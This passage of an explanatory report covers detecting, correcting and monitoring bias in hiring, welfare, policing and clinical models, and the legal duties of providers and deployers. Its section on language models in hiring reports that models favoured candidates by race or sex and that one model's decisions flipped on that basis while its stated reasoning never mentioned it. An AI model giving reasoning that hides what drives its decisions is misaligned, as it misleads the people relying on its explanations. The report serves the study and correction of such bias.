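Chance may have played a part too. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a two-proportion z-test gives a z-score of 1.4, which chance could easily produce. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the men and 36.6% of the women, the z-score is 2.8, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

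The investigators decided which flags were wrong, so their judgement is another possible cause. If they cleared women and Dutch nationals more readily, both the caseworkers and the model would appear to have wrongly flagged those groups more often. But a similar check of the first version showed the opposite pattern, so the investigators' judgement can't be the whole explanation.

The people involved disagree about what the failure means. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that reweighting for migrants in general might leave migrant women worse off. He also thinks it is wrong to judge people by such predictions. In March 2022, the city's Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients, had called for an end to the project, arguing that the system was disproportionate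 when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The pilot is good evidence that this model was not ready, but weak evidence that no such model could be fair, because the city had tried only one correction, for one attribute. The council's objection doesn't depend on the pilot's result, since even an unbiased system would have put every applicant through an automated check because of a few.

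### Thresholds, human review and stopping

A deployer can change a threshold in an afternoon, but a single cut-off for everyone is an imprecise way to correct a gap between groups. If the call-centre firm invited everyone with a score of at least 20%, it would invite 95% of men and 85% of women. The impact ratio would rise from 0.78 to 0.89, but the firm would have 900 people to interview instead of 400, and it would still reject women at three times the rate of men. Separate cut-offs for men and women could close the gap exactly, but the firm would then treat some men and women with the same score differently.

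Human review works when the reviewer has information that the model lacks. Amsterdam planned several stages of review. The entry *Researchworthiness* in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register describes one employee who checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second who investigated and a third who made the decision. Staff were also trained not to trust the model too much. Checking flagged applications can spare a wrongly flagged person an investigation, but it can't find people the model wrongly passed over. Reviewers who see one case at a time also can't notice a difference between groups.

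Stopping a harmful system doesn't necessarily end the harm to people, because whatever replaces it may also be biased. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, whose own bias it had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". An organisation should therefore compare a flawed model with its replacement. It could also use the data for something else. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Its mistakes would be far less harmful.

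### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Developers can build a correction into training by adding a penalty to the error that the fitting procedure tries to reduce:

total = prediction error + λ × difference in selection rates

A larger λ makes the difference smaller but the model less accurate. The developer needs to know each person's group to train the model, but not to run it. The penalty controls the difference only on the training sample. The hiring-test company pymetrics constrained its models in a similar way, and some still had adverse impact on real applicants.

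The developer may be able to correct the pattern without giving up any accuracy. Imagine 100 men and 100 women, with 50 in each group who would do a job well. One model wrongly accepts 20 men and wrongly rejects 20 women, so it selects 70 men and 30 women. Another wrongly accepts 10 people in each group and wrongly rejects 10 others, so it selects 50 men and 50 women. Both are right about 160 of the 200 people. Researchers use the term "model multiplicity" for the existence of equally accurate models, and they call the fairer one a "less discriminatory algorithm".

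Black and colleagues argue that a less discriminatory algorithm almost always exists and that organisations should have a legal duty to look for one. Developers already train many versions of a model with different features, settings and ways of filling in missing values, and keep the most accurate. They could also record each version's selection rates and, among versions of similar accuracy, keep the one with the smallest disparity between groups. For the fairly simple models common in lending and hiring, this adds little cost. The search helps less when a model is already very accurate, because there are few errors to redistribute.

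The lender Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor look for versions of its model with smaller racial disparities. The monitor found that the existing model approved significantly fewer Black applicants than white ones. By trying different combinations of inputs and adjusting the model's settings, it found several alternatives with smaller disparities. The difference in performance between these and the original was within the margin of uncertainty of Upstart's own measure. Upstart replied that the monitor's approach would reduce accuracy unacceptably, and the two sides never agreed on what counted as equal performance. An organisation should therefore define equal performance before it starts looking for alternatives.

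A correction needs to be confirmed on fresh data. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, point out that a rule can nearly always be built with perfect accuracy on one set of records and no disparity on another by memorising both, but it would be useless for new applicants. They also prove that finding the least discriminatory model can be computationally intractable. In practice, though, randomly generated alternatives sometimes reduced disparities on new data without losing accuracy.

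A firm could in principle search for a less discriminatory model indefinitely. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes that the firm keep training models as long as the expected reduction in disparity is large enough to justify another attempt.

Requiring an alternative model to be as accurate as the original can preserve the effects of a bad label. The call-centre firm's model would fail this test if it stopped using the employment gap, because it would no longer reproduce the recruiter's decisions. Black and colleagues acknowledge that faulty labels distort measured accuracy, and they use the strict standard mainly to show that alternatives exist even when accuracy must be equal.

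### Editing a readable model by hand

When experts can see a pattern and know that it is wrong, they can correct it directly. *Interpretability, Then What?* presents GAM Changer, a tool for editing additive models. These models have the form

g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here g(y) is the predicted outcome on a suitable scale, β₀ is a starting value, and each f is a curve for one feature. A user can therefore redraw one curve without changing the others. GAM Changer displays the curve, and the user can select part of it and flatten it, replace it with a straight line, make it rise or fall steadily, or delete it.

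A physician used it on a model trained on 26,564 young patients to predict who would need treatment for sepsis. The predicted risk peaked at a body temperature around 96°F. There is no medical reason for a patient at 96°F to be in more danger than one at 95°F, so the physician drew a line across the peak. The predicted risk also dipped between 103°F and 104°F, perhaps because doctors wait to see whether medicine brings a fever down. The physician flattened that dip to avoid making feverish children look healthier than they were. The physician kept a plateau in the curve for breathing rate, since asthma and similar illnesses raise a child's breathing rate without sepsis.

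In the pneumonia model, patients over 100 had about the same predicted risk as people 30 years younger. The team raised their predicted risk to match that of slightly younger patients. Overall accuracy fell by 0.0004, and the edit caused false alarms for two of the 28 affected patients in the sample. The tool also showed that the edit affected a disproportionate number of women, who live longer. The tool logs every change, and users can undo any of them.

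Experts may disagree about what needs correcting. Seven data scientists tried the tool on a loan model that gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five thought the pattern made sense, perhaps because such people have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five raised the scores anyway, one because they thought people shouldn't be penalised for having no debt. Another two left the scores alone. One participant worried that the tool would let anyone in charge of a model add whatever relationship they liked.

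Hand-editing one curve also leaves parts of the pattern in related curves. If a model has one curve for asthma and another for asthma medicine, deleting the asthma curve leaves part of the pattern in the medicine curve. Hand-editing also works only on models that people can read.

### Instructions and internal changes in language models

The obvious way to correct a language model is to tell it not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four anti-bias instructions in hiring. The instructions worked in simple tests, where the interview rates of Black and White candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points in all four open models.

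Karvonen and Marks then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. With details about Meta, the gaps for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash were 6 to 9 points. Asking these three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across the tests, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black and female candidates. Deleting phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

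Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped with the candidate's race or sex on 63 CVs, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

Karvonen and Marks also changed the models' internal representations. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called an activation. They averaged the activations for texts about White people and for texts about Black people, and the difference between the averages gave them a direction associated with race. They did the same for sex. Every activation has a position along each direction. If the average position is 6 for one group and 2 for the other, the method moves every activation to the midpoint, 4, and leaves the rest of it unchanged:

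v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction, v·u is the position along it and b is the midpoint. They applied this at every layer of the model and to every piece of text.

The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. The method also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, although the directions came from a separate set of invented examples. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, scores fell by 0.1 and 0.5 points for two models, but by 1.1 and 3.7 for the two Gemma 3 models.

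These results favour internal changes over instructions, at least for race and sex in the models tested. Karvonen and Marks covered only Black and White candidates and only men and women, and most of their prompts had no detailed job description. The method would not stop a model from marking down candidates for employment gaps. It also requires access to the model's internals, so a deployer that buys a closed service has to rely on the provider to apply it.

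Other internal changes have been less successful. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations, to reduce bias against that dialect in six models. Steering reduced one measure of bias by 7% to 21%, more than fine-tuning did, but the models still often continued African American English text in standard English.

Steering can also unintentionally change other behaviours. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards one behaviour at a time and scored them on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours they tested showed a side effect. In one model, for example, steering towards admitting uncertainty made answers less thorough. Moving activations to a midpoint is a different operation and may do less damage, but a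 deployer should still repeat its usual quality tests after any internal change.

### Whether a correction is itself unequal treatment

Several remedies use people's group membership, and critics object that this replaces one kind of unequal treatment with another. The objection is strongest against separate cut-offs for different groups. If the call-centre firm invites women who score 40% but rejects men who score 45%, those men can fairly say they were rejected because of their sex.

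Most of the other remedies don't do this. Reweighting uses sex during training, but the finished model gives identical CVs identical scores. An organisation that chooses between finished models uses group membership even less, because it looks only at totals. Black and colleagues rely on this distinction to answer critics who cite the US Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against affirmative action in college admissions. The court objected to race as a deciding factor for individual applicants, and a developer who compares models makes no decision about any individual. Black and colleagues accept that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns. They also wrote before the Justice Department's 2026 opinion against the federal guidelines on unequal outcomes, so an employer can't assume that US authorities will share their view.

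Somebody still loses a place because the firm preferred one model's totals to another's. But when two models are equally accurate, nobody is entitled to be judged by the one that happens to favour them. The loss is harder to justify when the correction lowers accuracy on a sound label, because the firm then passes over people who would have done better.

A correction therefore removes a disadvantage if the records are skewed against a group, and gives the group an advantage if they are not. Fixing the measurement, for example by replacing the faulty keyboard, avoids the dispute, so an organisation should look for such a fix first.

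Amsterdam reweighted its data without settling this question. It gave less weight in training to non-Western applicants whom investigators had found worth investigating. This corrected a bias if the investigators had been too suspicious of foreigners, but if they were right, it made the model more likely to miss real errors in one group. The city knew that its labels were subjective, but it didn't know how skewed they were or which group they favoured.

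## Monitoring after launch and after retraining on local data

Amsterdam's welfare model wrongly flagged one group too often in its first test and a different group in its live pilot. Any system can change like this after passing its tests, because the tests covered only certain people, certain working habits and one version of the model.

The people a model assesses can change after launch. If the call-centre firm starts advertising to mothers returning to work, more of its female applicants will have employment gaps, and the same model will reject a larger share of women. Working practices can change too, as when a laboratory moves its routine blood tests to 3 am. The model itself may also change, if the provider updates it or someone retrains it on records it helped to produce.

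*Emerging algorithmic bias* followed surgical risk models over ten years. The hospital readmission model got worse overall, but the gap between racial groups stayed about the same. The model for pneumonia after surgery became less well calibrated, mainly for men, which brought men's and women's results closer together. A manager who tracked only the gap would have recorded this as an improvement, so organisations should track each group's results as well as the gap.

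Updates can harm some people even when they improve the model overall. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) examined an update at two hospitals that added new data to a model. The updated model caught more patients overall, but patients without the new data fell behind tested patients on the alert lists. Because doctors order tests unevenly across groups, the study recommends reporting how many patients without the new data the alert list still catches, overall and by group.

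### Inspections that confirm the prediction

A hypothetical city makes 100 restaurant inspections a month across two districts, North and South. In each district, one inspection in five finds a fault. Inspectors used to work mostly in North, so the records start with 60 faults there and 40 in South. A model now assigns inspectors to districts based on the recorded faults.

| Rule | Monthly inspections, North and South | Faults on record after a year, North and South | North's share of faults |
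|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to recorded faults | 60 and 40 | 204 and 136 | 60% |
| All in the district with more recorded faults | 100 and 0 | 300 and 40 | 88% |

Under the proportional rule, inspectors find 12 faults a month in North and 8 in South, so each month's results seem to confirm the original 60% and the city never learns that the districts are the same. Under the other rule, North looks worse in the records every month. This is a feedback loop, and an ordinary accuracy check would miss it because most recorded faults turn up where the model predicted.

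The best-known example is predictive policing. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared police records in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use from a public health survey. Drug arrests were about 200 times as common in some largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere, while estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. They then ran the police records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sells predictive policing systems. It would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people. When they assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, its predictions concentrated increasingly on the same places.

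The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not use predictions PredPol had made for a police force. Critics also objected that PredPol does not predict drug crime. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that even representative records become unrepresentative once patrols follow the predictions. That seems right as long as police find more crime where they spend more time. But the 20% was an assumption, so the simulation can't show how strong the loop is in practice.

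*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves, for a simple model, that a system updated with the crimes its own patrols find can end up sending every patrol to the same district. In the model, an urn holds balls of two colours, one for each district. Each day a ball drawn at random decides where the officer goes, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of that district's colour goes into the urn. Suppose a visit finds crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other. Patrols in proportion to crime would spend 52% of their time in the second district, but in the model they eventually go there every day. Adding crimes reported by residents weakens the effect without removing it. In the paper's simulations of PredPol's own algorithm, the predictions fluctuated wildly between runs instead of settling on one district.

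They propose discarding a larger share of the records from places that get more visits. In the invented city, 60% of inspections go to North, so the city would keep a random 40% of the faults found there and 60% of those found in South. That leaves an average of 4.8 a month from each (12 × 0.4 and 8 × 0.6), so the two districts correctly appear equal. The method needs some inspections in both districts. It also assumes that inspectors look equally hard in both, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it may fail otherwise.

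### Missing outcomes for rejected people

In a feedback loop, the organisation gathers too much evidence from some places. With selective labels, it has no evidence about the people it turned away. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply to the call-centre firm, and 100 in each group would do the job well.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Hired | 100 | 50 |
| Hired and do well | 80 | 40 |
| Rejected | 100 | 150 |
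| Rejected but would have done well (not on record) | 20 | 60 |

The firm's records show that 80% of the men and 80% of the women it hired did well, so the model looks equally reliable for both. But the model turned away 20% of the capable men and 60% of the capable women. Retraining it on the people the firm hired won't correct this, because the records don't show how the 60 capable women it rejected would have performed. The only warning in the records is the gap in selection rates, which were 50% for men and 25% for women.

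Courts face the same problem, because Ensign and colleagues note that they learn whether someone reoffends only if they release that person.

If the firm hired some rejected applicants at random, on average 40% of the women and 20% of the men would do well. It would have to hire about 80 of each to have a good chance of confirming the difference, which could take several rounds.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

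A warning that helps staff prevent harm can look like a false alarm in the records. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients who speak the staff's language and 100 who need an interpreter, and 40 in each group would get worse without help. Nurses prevent this for 20 patients in the first group but only 5 in the second, because it takes longer to find out what is wrong when an interpreter is needed. In the records, 20% of the flags then appear correct for patients who speak the staff's language and 35% for the others. An auditor might conclude that the model flags too many patients who speak the staff's language and raise the threshold for them, although they are the patients it helps most.

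Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose estimating how many bad outcomes the extra treatment prevented and adding them back. In the example, that would restore the 40 in each group. The method worked well in their simulations, but it requires a sound estimate of the treatment's effect and assumes that the model influences staff only through its alerts.

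A hospital could avoid the estimate by withholding alerts for a random sample of patients. Ansari and colleagues object that this may put patients at risk once staff rely on the alerts. Giving extra checks to a random sample of unflagged patients seems easier to defend. It measures how many sick patients the model misses, but not how many of its alerts are wrong.

### Fair in one hospital and not in the next

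A correction that balances a model's errors between two groups in one set of patients may not do so at another hospital, because the errors may change more for one group than for the other.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the fairness of medical imaging AI on chest X-rays from six datasets in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024). Their preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), describes 3,456 models trained on images from Boston to detect four findings. Some had ordinary training, and others were trained with methods meant to remove bias. With ordinary training, the rate at which models missed an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Some of the correction methods closed that gap with little loss of accuracy.

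The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but fairness did not carry over as reliably. In 5 of 16 combinations of finding and patient characteristic, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In another three, the link between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was positive but weak.

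A gap in error rates between women and men can appear when a model is used on images from a new place. One model, trained in California to recognise normal X-rays, wrongly classified sick women and men as healthy at almost the same rate on Californian images. On images from Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

gap at new site = gap at old site + change for women − change for men = 0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.2 points

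A hospital that knows only the gap at the old site therefore has just one of the three numbers it needs.

Choosing the fairest model in Boston was also a poor way to find one that would be fair elsewhere. Yang and colleagues got smaller fairness gaps at new sites, on average, by choosing models whose internal features contained the least information about patients' age, sex or race. This rule is useful for a developer with no data from the new site, but the result is an average over 42 tests, so a hospital still needs to check the model on its own patients.

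Lasko and colleagues list reasons why medical models fail at new sites. Some are mistakes in development. A model may have learned chance patterns in the training data, or may rely on information that will be missing when staff use it. For example, if a research team numbers all its sick patients before its healthy ones, a model can learn that low patient numbers mean illness. Hospitals may also use different codes for the same laboratory test. Careful work can prevent these failures, but patients and medical practice will still differ between hospitals. Diet, genes and exposure to pollution affect how common a disease is, and local practice affects who gets a test, when and on which machine. Any of these problems can create a gap between groups if it affects one group more.

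Including a new hospital's data in training often restores a model's performance there, but Lasko and colleagues note that the retrained model can do little better than chance at a third hospital.

### Epic's sepsis model, before and after local training

The Epic Sepsis Model's accuracy at individual hospitals is an example of what local training can change. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, an independent test at the University of Michigan's hospital, found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and had an AUC of 0.63. Epic's own estimates were 0.77 to 0.83, according to NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, partly because Epic and the study defined sepsis differently. A later study of nine hospitals, summarised in University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict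 depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can train on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had trained it locally. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at every site. Because no site used the new version without local training, the study can't separate the effect of that training from Epic's other changes.

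Even after local training, scores were not comparable between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to send an alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare, in Atlanta, at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more patients with sepsis. Even with the right local threshold, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

In August 2025, Epic counted more than 100 organisations still using the old version of its sepsis model and 95 using the new one. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports a review that found an average AUC of 0.65 for the model. Epic replied that the review mostly covered first-generation models. The review and Epic may both be right, so a hospital needs to know which version it has before it relies on either.

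Wong and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group. But they compared AUCs and typical scores, not the share of cases missed at the alert threshold. As with the chest X-ray models, similar AUCs don't guarantee similar error rates. Their definition of sepsis also counted only patients who received antibiotics and had samples taken to look for infection. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, the audit would wrongly count more of that group's patients as not having it.

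Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts, tested the new version of the sepsis model before showing its scores to doctors. It trained the model on about 250,000 past visits, then ran it silently on 198,494 new ones (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis. Under the definition used in training, it was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for White patients. Weekly checks found no drift over nearly six months. Because nobody saw the scores, they could not affect patients' treatment, so a silent run is a good baseline for later comparisons.

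Retraining a model on more data can make it more or less fair. Tan and Shen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, added records from other hospitals or departments to the training data of intensive-care models. This sometimes helped and sometimes hurt both fairness and performance, and many intuitive ways of choosing what to add proved unreliable. Tan and Shen got better results for patient groups by combining new data with recalibration, which adjusts a model's scores after training.

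Local retraining can also bring back a local prejudice. If the call-centre firm buys a general hiring model and retrains it on the firm's own file, the retired recruiter's dislike of employment gaps becomes a strong pattern in the training data again. If the file includes hires that the model recommended, the model is learning partly from its own recommendations. The firm should therefore mark every record that the model influenced.

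### How many people a test needs

The number of people needed in each group to detect a difference between two selection rates is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true selection rates, 1.96 is the usual threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the gap (80% power). For rates of 50% and 40%, whose impact ratio is exactly four fifths, n is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 people per group. Detecting a gap between rates of 50% and 45% takes about 1,560 people per group.

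If 30 men and 30 women apply to the call-centre firm each month, it needs nearly 13 months of applications to detect the larger gap reliably. Small deployers therefore have to pool months or sites, although pooling can hide a gap that exists in only some of them. The firm can also run paired tests on invented or past CVs, which don't require new applicants.

Medical audits face similar limits. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit of two models at Stanford that predict which patients may die within a year. The audit took 115 person-hours over 8 to 10 months. The most common obstacles to repeating it routinely were poor demographic data and lack of access to data. The team calculated that they needed 176 patients to check overall calibration in primary care, but checking each group as precisely would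 take far more. To avoid waiting for deaths, the team asked doctors if they would be surprised if a patient died within one or two years. This is quick, but it tests the model against doctors' opinions, which may have the same bias.

### A monitoring plan

A plan should set out the checks and the response to a bad result before launch. This one would suit the call-centre firm.

| When | What to do | What should trigger action |
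|---|---|---|
| Every application | Log the inputs, score, model version, cut-off, final decision and any override with its reason, and store group data separately | A missing log or an unannounced change of version |
| Every month | Compare applicants' features, missing values and selection rates with those at launch, by group | A clear shift in any group |
| Every quarter | Calculate impact ratios for each job, and results for people hired | A ratio below 0.8, or a fall in one group's results |
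| Before an update or retraining | Run the old and new versions on the same CVs and repeat the paired tests | One group loses noticeably more places than another |

*SMART*, a proposed format for documenting medical AI, gives an example monitoring plan in which staff review calibration and each group's AUC every quarter. They retest the model if the outcome's prevalence changes by more than 10% or if the AUC falls below 0.72. A deployer should also set a limit on the gap in AUC between groups, because the overall AUC can stay above 0.72 while a small group's falls well below it.

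A bad result should not always stop the system, because it may be a false alarm. With four independent tests a year at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19%. An organisation could investigate after one bad quarter and pause the model if the gap continues or the pooled figures confirm it. If an error could seriously hurt someone, the organisation should pause the model before investigating. It also needs a tested way of working without the model, or staff will be reluctant to turn the model off.

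Complaints and staff overrides can expose problems sooner than quarterly figures. One complaint may reveal that the software has recorded two years of study abroad as an employment gap, and staff can then search for other applicants with the same error. But a low number of complaints is weak evidence that the system is working properly, because rejected applicants often don't know that a model assessed them.

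Override rates can have more than one explanation. Suppose the model rejects 300 women and 250 men, and recruiters reverse the decision for 30 of the women (10%) and 8 of the men (3%). The model may be underrating women, or the recruiters may be favouring them. The firm can learn more by comparing how the people hired after an override do in the job with how other recruits do. If overrides become rare, the model may have improved, or the recruiters may have stopped questioning it.

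Recruiters choose which decisions to override, so those cases can't replace a random sample. An organisation needs a random sample whenever the model's decisions determine which outcomes the organisation sees and a mistake would do little harm. The firm could interview a random 5% of the applicants its model rejects, without telling interviewers which ones. The city could choose 10 of its 100 monthly inspections at random, so that it keeps learning about both districts. Both should label the randomly chosen cases in their records and test every retrained model on them separately.

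## Dividing duties between provider and deployer

The call-centre firm can't carry out its monitoring plan alone, because the firm and its provider each hold information that the other lacks.

| Check | Who is best placed to do it | What the other party has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the label fits the goal | Provider | The deployer's actual goal |
| Proxies and shortcuts in the training data | Provider | Local history, such as how a past recruiter treated CVs |
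| Selection rates for each job | Deployer | Every score, with the model version |
| Error rates | Deployer | Scores for rejected people as well |
| Paired tests | Either | Access to the model, or realistic cases |
| Effects of an update | Both | The old and new versions, and local cases to run through them |
| Patterns across many customers | Provider | Permission to compare customers' results |

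A deployer that trains its own model has to do all of this itself. One that retrains a bought model has to run the provider's checks on the data it adds.

### Terms to put in the contract

A deployer has the most influence before it signs. It should ask for the following.

1. A description of where the training records came from, including the years, the places and whether another model generated any of them.
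2. The exact label, who chose it and which alternatives they considered.
3. Results for each group in the use the deployer has in mind, meaning the same kind of job or patient and the same cut-off.
4. Notice of every update, with enough time to run both versions on the same cases before the new one goes live.
5. Access for paired tests, and freedom to show the results to a regulator.
6. Logs of inputs, scores and versions that the deployer can match to later outcomes.
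7. A right to pause the system or leave the contract without penalty if a test exposes a harmful gap.

The deployer should offer something in return, such as outcome data without names. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) also advises employers to agree in advance on who owns the applicant data and scores, and on what the provider must do if somebody sues or a regulator investigates. A small firm may be unable to change a large vendor's standard terms, but it can still ask these questions before buying. If a vendor won't say which label its model was trained to predict, the firm has a good reason to buy elsewhere.

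Some providers offer an audit certificate instead, which can be accurate but of little use to a particular customer. For example, lowering the call-centre firm's cut-off from 50% to 20% raised its impact ratio from 0.78 to 0.89. A provider that audited the model at the 20% cut-off could truthfully report a ratio above four fifths, while a customer using the 50% cut-off would fall below it with the same model and applicants. Pooling customers' data causes the same problem, as the pymetrics records showed. A certificate also covers only one version of the model, and auditors normally accept the provider's label without checking it.

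### What the court decided about Workday

The leading case on whether a provider is liable is Mobley v. Workday, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that from 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for race, age and disability discrimination.

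US employment law covers an employer and "any agent" of an employer. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin held that an outside company can be liable as an employer if an employer has delegated traditional functions such as hiring to it. She found that the plaintiff, Mobley, had plausibly alleged this about Workday. At that stage a judge has to assume that the allegations are true, so she did not find that Workday's tools discriminate, or even that they work as he describes. Press accounts can easily misreport this because the order contains the words "Workday does qualify as an agent", but the same sentence bases that conclusion on what the tools "are alleged" to do.

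She reasoned that liability depends on the function an employer has handed over, whether a person or a program performs it. An earlier court had held a benefits administrator liable for using mortality tables that led to higher payments to men, and in her view the administrator should not escape liability by selling the employer software that makes the same calculations. Lin also gave the example of a vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers don't know about the screening, so they have no discriminatory intent, and if the law didn't cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

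The order also limits the theory. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and drop everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire. The order doesn't settle the less clear case of an employer prompting a general language model to rate CVs. The model helps to decide, but its provider may not know that anybody is using it for hiring.

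Lin dismissed several of Mobley's other claims. She rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency, since Mobley found the vacancies himself. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them, though Mobley may ask to restore those claims if evidence of intent turns up. The disparate-impact claims, which concern unequal effects and don't require intent, survived.

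The case has since grown. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants over 40 can join. Workday speculated that the collective might include "hundreds of millions" of people, but records from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California show that she did not consider the number a reason to withhold notice from them. In June 2026 she also let claims under California law go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she held Workday directly responsible under that law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. She also let one plaintiff argue that hiring tools can use medical leave as a proxy for disability. The call-centre firm's employment gaps could raise the same complaint.

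Courts disagree on whether rejected applicants can bring disparate-impact claims about age. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have held that they can't. Lin ruled in March 2026 that they can, and in early July she refused to let Workday appeal that point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that she refused because an appeal would not bring the case materially closer to its end. The two sides were still exchanging evidence, and no court had decided whether the tools discriminate. Other courts are also free to reject Lin's view of vendors as agents, since she is a single trial judge.

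### Two parties, neither with the evidence

The dispute over evidence in Mobley's case shows how contract wording can affect who must provide the data needed to test for bias. The plaintiffs wanted Workday's customers' applicant data to find out whether the tools treat groups differently, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand it over. Workday's standard contract gives each customer ownership of its own content, and the judge found that Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Yet Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that when the plaintiffs asked customers for the data, some told them to get it from Workday.

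The judge also refused access to Workday's own bias tests. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so the tests were covered by attorney–client privilege, which keeps such advice confidential. A public fact sheet stating that Workday tests for bias did not waive the privilege. PYMNTS reports that Workday must produce the historical data behind its audits, but Maatman and colleagues, who cite the order page by page, and CDF Labor Law both report that the court denied the request. Workday did have to produce reports on its own workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire its staff.

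Maatman and colleagues conclude that companies should run bias tests under their lawyers' direction. This is sound advice for a defendant, but it makes the results harder for deployers to get. Workday limited access to its tests to people who needed them to give legal advice, according to the order as quoted by the law firm Houston Harbaugh. A provider that shared such results with customers for ordinary business reasons would weaken its claim to privilege, which gives it a reason to refuse. The deployer should therefore ask for a separate test, intended for customers from the start, and also run its own.

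### The European Union

The EU's AI Act divides duties by role. It covers providers that sell into the EU, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, which include most systems used for hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits.

Under Article 10 of the Act, which covers data governance, the provider must document where the data came from and what they are supposed to measure. It must also look for gaps and for biases likely to lead to discrimination, especially through feedback loops, and take steps against them. Datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and they must suit the place and setting where people will use the system. A dataset that accurately records past prejudice could pass the test for errors, so the duty to look for bias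 matters more.

Under Article 26, the deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and representative. Public bodies and some private deployers, such as banks that score credit applicants, also have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

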